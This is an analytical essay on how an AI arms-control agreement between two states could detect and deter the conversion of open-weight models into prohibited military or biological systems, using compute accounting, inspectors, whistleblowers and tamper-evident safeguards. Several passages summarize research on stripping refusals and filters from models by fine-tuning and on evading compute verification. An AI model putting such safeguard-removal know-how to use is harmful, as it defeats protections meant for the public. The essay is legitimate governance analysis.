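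Centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas, removed most of that signature. A diffusion plant uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each unit of enrichment work, while a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50. At Heinonen's figure of 5,000 units, one weapon takes 12.5 million kilowatt-hours by diffusion or 250,000 by centrifuge. Spread over a year, that averages 1.4 megawatts for diffusion or 29 kilowatts for centrifuges. At the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, 29 kilowatts is about what 29 H100s draw in a data center.

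Outsiders still found secret centrifuge plants, but without a building the size of K-25 to look for, they had to rely on intelligence work, informants and inspectors. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz site in August 2002. In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders announced that their intelligence services had discovered a second plant, at Fordow, which Iran had designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Both plants came to light before they had produced material for a bomb.

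Uranium leaves particles behind, which helped inspectors looking for enrichment. The traces the IAEA found at Natanz in 2003 were evidence of what had been there. Inspectors wouldn't have this advantage with AI, because a converted model leaves no comparable residue on a building or a chip.

A conversion barrier would be meant to reverse this history by making a compact process large again. It would work only if there were no other compact process A could use.

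### Checks inside declared facilities

If B can't tell from outside what A's data centers are doing, the agreement could let B's inspectors or instruments inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent ways of checking. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

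The paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, over a thousand times the compute of the forty attacks on the larger model. Conversion is therefore well below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed these checks. They also expect states to be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation.

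Some instruments can already recognize broad types of work. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. That is useful for enforcing a ban on training, but the agreement between A and B allows training for hospitals and logistics, and Gargiulo's categories don't separate a hospital's fine-tuning from fine-tuning for target selection. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also found that some other work registers as training, so a power reading alone might not prove that training took place.

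Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying work by its power use will be difficult when a state is trying to cheat, though easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code. They favor limits on how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside it but only slow ones to the outside, which would let it answer users' questions but not join a large training run. But 128 chips could do the 9,800 chip-hours of work estimated earlier for forty attacks in just over three days, so the limit would not stop conversion.

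Compute accounting is the technical check that a barrier would help most. A data center's operator keeps a record of every job, and verifiers test the record, for instance by rerunning part of a job. They then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. More accurate records let them detect smaller violations.

Suppose verifiers can account for 99 percent of the work in a data center. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so 72,000 would remain unexplained. Forty attacks, which take 9,800 chip-hours in total, would fit easily into that gap. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the gap would be only 7,200 chip-hours, too small to hide the attacks. A barrier that took 10^23 FLOP to overcome would use up the whole gap even at the larger site. That is a hundredth of the computation needed to force A above the detection floor, so a much weaker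 barrier would be enough if B can check A's accounts.

The barrier would still have to take far more work to overcome than any tested so far. Verifiers could also use the accounts only to check whether the declared jobs add up. To check whether a job that A had declared as hospital work really was, they would have to examine its data.

### Staff, informants and inspectors

People who work on a conversion know its purpose, which a power meter can't measure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, five protect whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Harack and colleagues' 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes all three. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim.

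These methods also depend less on size. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but as no use at 100. They rate whistleblower programs as very useful down to 16. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they concern hidden chips. A small team converting a model on chips that A owns openly might give outsiders even less to notice.

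A barrier could help if overcoming it took more people. Suppose that each person on the project has a 2 percent chance of alerting B, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98^*n*

where *n* is the number of people. A team of five gives B a 10 percent chance of finding out, a team of 20 gives it 33 percent, and a team of 50 gives it 64 percent. The real chances would depend on whom A chose, and a government can select for loyalty and punish disloyalty. Baker and colleagues likewise consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

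*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined 30 people chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons, often mixed with other motives, and only 13 percent did so anonymously. Four received death threats. A sample of well-known whistleblowers can't show how many insiders in similar positions kept quiet. The prevalence of moral motives suggests that a biological-weapons project would be more likely to produce an informant than a target-selection project, which many of A's engineers might regard as ordinary defense work.

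The kind of effort a barrier demands therefore matters more than the amount of computation. Three kinds of addition could help B:

- Rare expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while people with basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. Interviewers could keep in touch with much of the smaller group. If only top researchers could overcome a barrier, B would know whom to watch.
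- Specialist data. A filtered model forces A to collect the missing material, which may bring in scientists, translators or outside suppliers, unless A already has the staff and the data.
- Purchases and recruitment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring, along with interviews of researchers and people close to them. A barrier gives these methods something to find only if A can't manage with the staff and chips it has.

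Published attacks on safeguards required little of this. A barrier that depends on rare expertise may also stop working once one specialist finds a method that less skilled colleagues can follow.

If an informant did come forward, B would want to inspect the site. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and each country receives at most 20 inspections a year. But the draft's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A and B would need a different rule. Many of the attacks in the published tests would have taken less than 24 hours, so the work could be finished before inspectors arrived, though they might still find records, data or people willing to talk.

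### What inspectors would see

Inspectors have to examine more of A's lawful work if they need to catch smaller jobs. In the draft agreement, a state must report every training run above 10^22 FLOP and give inspectors access to all of the run's code and data. Scher and colleagues add protections, such as supervised access and a ban on removing storage devices. Relatively few organizations train at that scale, so the inspectors would see only a small part of the country's AI work.

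Catching conversion at today's scale would mean examining jobs a thousand times smaller. B's inspectors would see patient records from A's hospitals and supply routes from its logistics systems. Some of that information would help B in a war, which is the disclosure problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. A's military data centers would be the most sensitive sites and the ones B most wanted to check. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at such sites. That would protect A's secrets, but only if both sides trusted the automated checks.

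Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on small clusters that both sides have secured, so that a verifier could learn whether a job broke the rules without seeing the data. Nobody has yet built these clusters, and the verifiers would also need a test for the prohibited purpose. Data about pathogens might be fairly easy to recognize, but data for target selection could be much harder.

A barrier could reduce this exposure even if it never made the work visible from space. If overcoming the barrier required at least 10^22 FLOP, and A had no route that required less compute, inspectors looking for conversion could ignore every smaller job. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a model on one H100 for more than nine months before reaching that level.

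## Whether breaking a barrier shows intent

Even if A could overcome a barrier in an afternoon with a few chips, the barrier might make A's violation harder to excuse. Nuclear inspectors use weak devices for this reason. After checking a container of uranium, they may run a wire through the lid and fasten it with a numbered metal seal. Anyone with wire cutters can open the container, but the inspectors will find the damage on their next visit, and the state will have to explain it.

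A seal is tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that someone has interfered. Developers of model safeguards usually aim for tamper-resistance, which makes interference difficult. Even a barrier that A breaks quickly can show that A acted deliberately, provided A wouldn't have broken it by accident or during permitted work.

Seals provide good evidence because inspectors know what the intact seal looked like, can return to the same container, and can expect normal handling not to break the seal. A released model meets the first condition, since B can download the original and compare it with an altered copy. It doesn't meet the second, because A can convert one copy and show inspectors an unaltered one. Whether it meets the third, that normal handling leaves the barrier intact, depends on the barrier.

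### Safeguards that fail by accident

Routine fine-tuning often undoes the refusals that developers train into their models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes a well-meaning user who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary task, unintentionally weakens its safeguards, and then publishes the modified model.

Fine-tuning a model for medicine often makes it less safe by accident, though this can be avoided. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had fine-tuned for medicine. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found lower safety in three families of medical models but a consistent improvement in a fourth.

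An outsider may not be able to tell from how much safety a model has lost whether the loss was accidental or deliberate. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public adaptations of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. A version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored 1.92 points lower on safety than Meta's original. A version fine-tuned for writing code lost 3.05 points, another called Instruct-v2-FC lost 5.65, and one gained 6.19. The sample was small and not random, but it shows that a model can lose more safety by accident than another loses through deliberate removal.

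Han and Takahashi also built a patch that restores refusals without retraining. Across their Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered safety by 4.9 points on average, and the patch raised it by about 8.5. A model that refuses harmful requests today may therefore have had its refusals removed and then restored, and inspectors who only question it would not find out.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to do harm, from a "security regime", in which motivated attackers are. A barrier that only a determined attacker could break would fail in the security regime, but it would work well as a seal, because if A's copy had lost it, A could not plausibly blame ordinary fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues discuss developers' liability, not treaties, but the reasoning is similar.

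Breaking some existing safeguards would be better evidence of intent than their poor record against attackers suggests. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, withstood further training on ordinary encyclopedia text. Zloczower and colleagues wore down six safeguards in 72 runs, but they trained only on harmful examples, so their results don't show how often a hospital or a logistics company would break those safeguards by accident. SpecDef, however, slows fine-tuning for every purpose, so undoing it would show only that someone had wanted to adapt the model.

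### Weighing a finding

Suppose B obtains a copy of A's model and finds that the barrier is gone. The finding should raise B's suspicion only to the extent that violators are more likely to produce it than innocent users:

likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if A is violating ÷ chance of the finding if A is innocent

B multiplies its prior odds of a violation by this ratio. Suppose B initially thought a violation was 5 percent likely, which is odds of 5 to 95. If every violator and 20 percent of innocent users would break the barrier, the ratio is 5, the odds become 25 to 95, and the probability rises to about 21 percent. If only 1 percent of innocent users would break it, the ratio is 100, the odds become 500 to 95, and the probability rises to about 84 percent.

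| Violators who would produce the finding | Innocent users who would produce it | Likelihood ratio | B's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 21% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 19 | 50% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 84% |
| 100% | 0.28% | about 360 | 95% |

The strength of the barrier affects the calculation only indirectly, because fewer people will casually break a barrier if doing so takes effort. For B to be 95 percent sure, no more than about one innocent user in 360 could have broken the barrier.

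The 30 percent row allows for A's other routes. If A converts the original weights from a domestic laboratory, it has no barrier to break. Finding the barrier intact therefore does little to reassure B. If 30 percent of violators would have broken it, B's suspicion falls only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent.

B also has to consider how many users the model has. Suppose a hundred innocent institutions in A use the model, and each has a 1 percent chance of having broken the barrier. The chance that at least one of them has done so is 63 percent. Finding a broken barrier somewhere in A would then raise B's suspicion from 5 percent to less than 8 percent, even if every violator left a broken barrier that B could find. A broken barrier is much stronger evidence if B finds it at a particular laboratory that it already had reason to suspect.

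If B has the file, it can also test what the model does. If the model takes drone images and returns a ranked list of things to strike, B hardly needs the missing barrier as evidence of intent. The missing barrier matters more when the model's abilities are ambiguous, such as extensive knowledge of pathogens. But if a vaccine laboratory restored that knowledge, that would explain both the abilities and the missing barrier, so B shouldn't count them as two independent signs of guilt.

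### How often innocent users remove safeguards

Nobody has measured how many innocent institutions would break a given barrier. The available evidence mostly concerns hobbyists and small developers who remove models' refusals, and it shows that the practice is widespread. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. The models came from at least 1,055 producers, 61 percent of whom had published only one. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that 20 altered models complied with 80.0 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unaltered models.

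People give many reasons for wanting these models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Users complained about "paternalistic" filters and wanted altered models for horror stories and erotic role-play. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company lists cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and a counterterrorism researcher says police might use the models to simulate attacks. The story also reports that a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with such a model.

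10a Labs tried to estimate the balance between good and bad uses. It found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16 percent each. An AI model classified 25 percent of the programs as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

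People often try to get around a model's rules without touching its weights. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 28 percent of respondents had deliberately tried to do so through their prompts. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and the search for specific information were about equally common motives.

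None of this gives the innocent rate that B needs, because the counts don't show how many users left the safeguards alone and cover only models that people chose to publish. The 20 percent and 1 percent in the calculation are therefore illustrations. But the counts suggest that the rate can rise quickly when removal becomes easier. Before a free tool automated the work in November 2025, producers published about 89 original altered models a month, according to 10a Labs. Afterwards, they published about 338 a month. A barrier that provided useful evidence when few people knew how to break it could stop doing so within months.

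Lawful military users may be especially likely to remove refusals, as Scale AI did for Defense Llama. The agreement between A and B allows military work other than the two prohibited purposes, so A's armed forces could also remove refusals without breaking it. If nearly every military user does this, B can infer almost nothing about A's intent from finding a model without refusals on an army's server.

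Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of a model might be better evidence of intent. A novelist who wants a model to write horror stories has no reason to restore material on dangerous pathogens. The innocent users who would want it are mainly vaccine developers, disease-monitoring agencies and laboratories that work on defenses, and there are probably few enough of them for an agreement to list. B has no equivalent evidence for target selection, because developers can't separate out the underlying abilities.

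### What arms control has accepted as evidence of purpose

SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited heavy bombers, but both countries used similar aircraft for other jobs. To tell them apart, negotiators asked for "functionally related observable differences", features that satellites could see and that showed whether an aircraft could perform a bomber's mission. The Soviet Union agreed that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it would give such features to 31 bombers that it used as tankers. The differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a different coat of paint would not have been enough.

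The treaty never entered into force, though both sides said they would respect its limits for a time. The United States added a rounded fairing at the wing roots of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairing didn't affect whether the aircraft could launch a missile. Unlike the fairing, a barrier in a model is related to function, because A may have to remove it to build the prohibited system, but no satellite can see whether it is still there.

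Even physical inspection may not settle whether a conversion is genuine. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side modify launchers and bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and then stop counting them toward the treaty's limits. The United States converted 56 launch tubes on its submarines and 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, Russia said it couldn't confirm that the converted tubes and bombers could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and it worried that the United States could reverse the conversions. The United States answered that it had followed the treaty. Russia was still making this complaint when it suspended its participation in February 2023.

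Russia and the United States were arguing about fewer than a hundred large objects that inspectors could visit, whereas A and B would have to agree on a test for an invisible change in a file. They could choose a set of questions and treat a filtered model as tampered with if it scored above a set threshold. But two teams that tested the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* in different ways reached very different figures for its resistance. Without a test agreed in advance, A could dispute the result, as Russia and the United States disputed the bombers.

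Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent is closer to the evidence a barrier might provide. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. When Iran began producing the 60 percent material in April 2021, France, Germany and the United Kingdom said it had "no credible civilian need for enrichment at this level". Iran said it wanted the material to make medical isotopes. It turned about two kilograms into targets for that purpose, but it had 440 kilograms by June 2025.

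The innocent rate for this finding was also very low. The IAEA called Iran the only state without nuclear weapons to produce such material. Yet in March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran may have wanted bargaining power or the option to build a bomb later. A calculation that considers only innocent states and states building a weapon omits these motives. A might likewise break a barrier to shorten the work in a future crisis, without having decided to make the prohibited system. If the agreement bans only the finished system, A could truthfully say it had complied.

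The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to manufacture nuclear weapons but doesn't define "manufacture". In July 1968 William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained the US reading to a Senate committee. He said facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. The ban would cover a prototype bomb and "components which could only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device", but not enrichment or stockpiling for a peaceful program under inspection. Inspection would help to allay suspicion, he added, but wouldn't settle whether an activity violated the treaty.

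An innocent state would have no reason to hold a component whose only use is in a bomb, so finding one is strong evidence on its own. A broken barrier is more like enrichment, which has several uses, so observers must judge its purpose from the circumstances. Training data that paired enemy positions with orders of attack would be closer to Foster's single-use component, and B would learn more from finding it than from finding that a model had lost its refusals. Foster's criteria were one government's reading of a treaty, and other states could disagree with them, so A and B would do better to write their own criteria into the agreement.

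### How A could deny responsibility

A seal is evidence only because inspectors return to check it. But A can alter a private copy unseen, so B first needs the converted file, records of the work or testimony from someone involved. B would have to get these through the detection methods already described.

The file might not convince anyone else. B would say it came from one of A's laboratories. A could reply that B had downloaded the same public model and broken the barrier itself, which might have cost very little. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most safety protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Nuclear inspectors avoid this kind of dispute by numbering and attaching each seal themselves. B's government may believe its source, but third countries would probably want supporting evidence, such as training records from A's computers or a copy that inspectors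 had collected in A's presence.

If A can't deny that the work happened, it can blame someone else. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on uranium enrichment, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad and said he had acted without the government's authority. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many outsiders doubted Khan had acted alone, but Pakistan wouldn't let foreign investigators question him. A could disown a contractor who had fine-tuned a model on a rented server more easily than Pakistan could disown Khan. The missing barrier might show that somebody acted deliberately, but not that A's government had ordered it.

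Defensive research creates a more difficult problem, because it may require the same act. A laboratory that wants to know what help a terrorist could get from a model has to test it without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides software that removes safeguards so researchers can measure what the model does without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of it to be more dangerous in biology and cyber attack, to estimate the worst that others might do with the model.

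Secret work of this kind can look suspicious, as biological defense has shown. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could produce germs. Officials said that the projects were defensive and that the Biological Weapons Convention permitted them, but the United States had not told the convention's other parties about them. An outsider who discovered the bomblet would have had trouble telling the work apart from a weapons program.

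### Declaring removal in advance

An agreement can permit defensive research on condition that states declare it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members make small quantities of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A member may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and must declare the facilities that make them and open those facilities to inspection. A and B could likewise allow named laboratories to remove barriers for testing. They would also have to control copying, because a limit on quantity does little to contain a file that is easy to copy.

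A register of authorized removals would also make unregistered removals more suspicious. Suppose that 20 percent of innocent users have a reason to break the barrier, and that 95 percent of those users register first. Only 1 percent of innocent users would then have an unregistered broken barrier. Finding one would raise B's suspicion from 5 percent to 84 percent, compared with 21 percent if there were no register. This gain doesn't require a stronger barrier, but the barrier must still survive ordinary fine-tuning, because users who break it without knowing can't register.

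A could abuse the register by entering its weapons project as defensive research. If half of all violators did this, the likelihood ratio for an unregistered removal would fall from 100 to 50, and B would put the probability of a violation at about 72 percent after finding one. B would also need to inspect some of the registered laboratories to catch the violators that had registered. A might refuse, because those laboratories would be among its most sensitive sites.

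A register that only A kept would prove little, because A could add an entry after B caught it removing a barrier. A could instead send each entry in encrypted form to a neutral body and reveal the contents only if B challenged a removal. This would fix the date of each entry when A sent it, without giving B a list of A's biological defense projects.

A and B could go further and make undeclared removal of the barrier a breach in itself. B would then have to prove that A removed the barrier without declaring it, but not why. Nuclear inspections already work partly this way. In September 2005 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to report nuclear material and activities, without needing proof that Iran had tried to build a bomb.

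The 2015 Iran agreement contained an even closer precedent. It barred Iran from certain work useful for designing a nuclear explosive, including computer simulations of one. It also restricted some equipment that had civilian uses, such as systems that set off explosives at several points at once. Iran could use this equipment only if the agreement's joint commission approved a non-nuclear purpose and the work was subject to monitoring. Using it without approval would have been a violation, whatever Iran's reason.

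The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty prohibits. A similar clause for models could also deal with the excuse about contractors. If A had to prevent undeclared removal by its contractors, it would be responsible for failing to do so even if it hadn't ordered the work. B could then show a breach without showing that A's leaders intended one.

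The clause would need to be narrow. If it covered every loss of refusals, a hospital could put A in breach by fine-tuning a model on patient records. If it covered every citizen, A would have to police hobbyists who publish altered models, most of whom have no connection to the government. Limiting the clause to government bodies and their contractors would exclude most of those cases, though A might then move the work to a laboratory that was private in name only. The agreement could also limit the clause to barriers that had been shown, in an agreed test, to survive ordinary fine-tuning. None of the releases in the Future of Life Institute's indicator had a tamper-resistant safeguard to test.

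A clause against removing barriers also doesn't cover a model that never had one. B could ask A to declare every unprotected model that its government bodies use, but that would include old downloads in offices and hospitals. The requirement would be more manageable if it covered only models above an agreed level of ability in hazardous biology. If only protected releases had reached that level, A would have to explain any undeclared, unprotected model above it, whether A had broken the barrier or obtained the original weights from a domestic developer.

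## Whether a state that expects exposure would hold back

Exposure deters a state only if the state expects something bad to follow. B could have a copy of A's converted model, training records and a witness, and still decide that responding would do it more harm than good. If A foresees that, better evidence won't deter A.

A barrier can discourage A in two ways. It can make conversion take more money, time or staff than the prohibited system is worth, which gives A a reason to hold back whether or not B ever finds out. It can also make A more afraid of how B and other states would respond, but only by helping B to notice the work in time or to reject A's excuses.

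### A's calculation

Let V be A's gain from the prohibited system if it escapes punishment, S the size of the penalty, c the conversion cost and p the chance of punishment. A violates the agreement if

(1 − p)V − pS − c > 0

Punishment requires B to detect the violation, other states to judge it deliberate, and someone to impose a penalty in time, so

p = chance of detection × chance of a finding of deliberateness × chance of a timely penalty

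The formula assumes that punishment cancels A's gain as well as imposing the penalty, and that A neither gains nor loses by complying.

Suppose V and S are both 100. If p is 0.1, A's expected payoff from violating is 79 when conversion costs 1, and still 70 when it costs 10. But if p is 0.5, the payoff is −1 even when conversion costs only 1. Each percentage point added to p lowers the payoff by 2, so raising the cost of conversion from 1 to 10 deters A about as much as raising the chance of punishment by 4.5 percentage points.

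Present safeguards would add far less than 9 units. If A would pay $1 billion for a system it values at 100 units, one unit is worth $10 million. We estimated earlier that a barrier adds at most a few hundred thousand dollars, which is less than a tenth of a unit.

The chance of punishment, p, is hard to raise because it is the product of the chances of detection, a finding of deliberateness and a timely penalty. If each is 0.5, p is only 0.125 and A's payoff from violating is 74. Raising the chance of a finding of deliberateness to 0.9 reduces the payoff to 54, and A still violates. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 0.79 to deter A at these values. If the chance of a timely penalty is 0.1, p cannot exceed 0.1, even with certain detection and perfect proof.

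These results depend on how A values the system and the penalty. In the table, all three chances are 0.5 and conversion costs 1 unless the column heading gives a different figure. A complies when the payoff is negative.

| Gain (V) | Penalty (S) | Payoff | Payoff if deliberateness is 0.9 | Payoff if conversion costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 74 | 54 | 65 |
| 100 | 400 | 36.5 | −13.5 | 27.5 |
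| 100 | 1,000 | −38.5 | −148.5 | −47.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.25 | 2.25 | −3.75 |
| 10 | 100 | −4.75 | −15.75 | −13.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 861.5 | 751.5 | 852.5 |

Better proof of intent changes A's decision only where the gain is 100 and the penalty 400. A higher conversion cost changes it only where the gain is 10 and the penalty 20. In the other four cases A makes the same choice with or without the barrier, because either the penalty already deters it or the gain is too large.

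The assumption that punishment cancels the gain is also optimistic for AI, since B could never confirm that A had deleted the converted model. If A kept the whole gain even when punished, its payoff would be V − pS − c. With V and S at 100, p at 0.5 and c at 1, the payoff is 49, compared with −1 under the original formula. B would then need a 99 percent chance of punishing A to deter it.

The payoff from complying may not be zero either. If A suspects that B is secretly converting models, and expects a payoff of −50 from being the only one to comply, it will violate even if it expects a payoff of −1 from doing so. The risk of false accusation also makes complying less attractive. If A expects a 10 percent chance of being punished while innocent, its expected payoff from complying falls by 10.

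### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms controllers paid too little attention to punishment. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, that the risk of detection might not deter a state unless it feared the consequences would outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "after detection—what?"

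According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. He thought that political and economic sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up. He also thought that the injured state might value its long-term policies more than punishing a past violation, and he doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

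Iklé divided military measures into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure, such as building the weapon the other side has built, returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. He thought this was a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught is no worse off than if there had been no agreement. He gave the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In A's calculation, a purely restorative response makes S zero. With V at 100 and c at 1, A would then violate the agreement unless the chance of punishment exceeded 99 percent.

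Punitive measures go further, as with a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off in the long run. But they burden the state that imposes them, which has to spend more on defense and risk a more intense arms race. Iklé argued that a state could deter violations only by showing in advance that it would accept both burdens. A will therefore consider whether B's budget and politics would allow it to respond, as well as whether B's satellites would detect a violation.

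If A converts a model for target selection, B's obvious restorative measure is to convert one of its own. If conversion is easy, B can catch up in the software quickly, which reduces what A gains by cheating. A barrier to conversion could slow B's reply as much as A's violation, unless B has a laboratory with the original weights. If A converts a model for biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid B to reply in kind, so B would have to rely on medical defenses, sanctions or the threat of force.

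Roberts found that, forty years after Iklé's article, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling disputes, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for serious violations. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement on its nuclear program in 1994. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

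Having more parties to an agreement doesn't guarantee a stronger response to a violation. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating didn't threaten them. Many governments might feel the same about a target-selection model that A had built for use against B. They would have more reason to worry about a biological weapon, which could spread to their own people. And if A were the United States or China, it could veto any Security Council penalty.

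Iklé also held that evidence must seem authoritative and impartial to the public. Roberts thought American evidence often failed this test. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration couldn't convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some governments may have found arguing about the evidence more convenient than joining in a punishment.

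### Five years over a Russian missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how slow a response can be even when the injured state is sure of its evidence. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had violated it by testing a prohibited cruise missile, but didn't leave the treaty until August 2019.

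In the meantime, the Obama administration tried to persuade Russia to return to compliance. By early 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile. That December the Trump administration restricted trade with two Russian companies over the violation and announced research on an American missile of the same type. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding only in December 2018. Russia denied the charge throughout. In January 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister and gave the range as 480 kilometers, just below the limit.

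Russia's testing method made the violation harder to prove. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from fixed launchers for missiles that a state meant to base at sea or on aircraft. Only someone who knew that both tests involved the same missile could see the violation. A could divide a conversion in a similar way, with one laboratory removing a barrier for defensive research and another fine-tuning the result.

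In terms of A's calculation, the United States had detected the violation and was convinced it was deliberate, but the penalty came too late. Russia had the missile in the field more than two years before the United States withdrew from the treaty. The response also restored the United States' position more than it punished Russia. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned, while Russia was free to deploy its own openly.

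The United States delayed partly because leaving the treaty would remove the remaining legal limit on Russian missiles and because its allies needed time to accept the evidence. When it eventually withdrew, it was responding to Russia, but American officials also wanted such missiles to counter China, which had never been a party to the treaty. But B might have similar reasons to hesitate, particularly if the agreement still restrained A in other ways.

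A patient response has sometimes reversed a violation. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. American officials made its removal a condition of a new treaty on strategic arms, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The unfinished radar hadn't yet given the Soviet Union much, and outsiders could watch its demolition. A finished converted model would already be useful to the state that made it, and outsiders couldn't watch its destruction.

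### What the United States and China have set up

The United States and China have begun to build channels for discussing AI, but none for punishing violations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations. When President Xi visited the White House that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said the two sides would meet again by November.

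Neither arrangement includes a means of verification or enforcement. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, rather than as arms control. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind. According to the analysis, these measures can still help states detect trouble, because once states have shared expectations about each other's behavior, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

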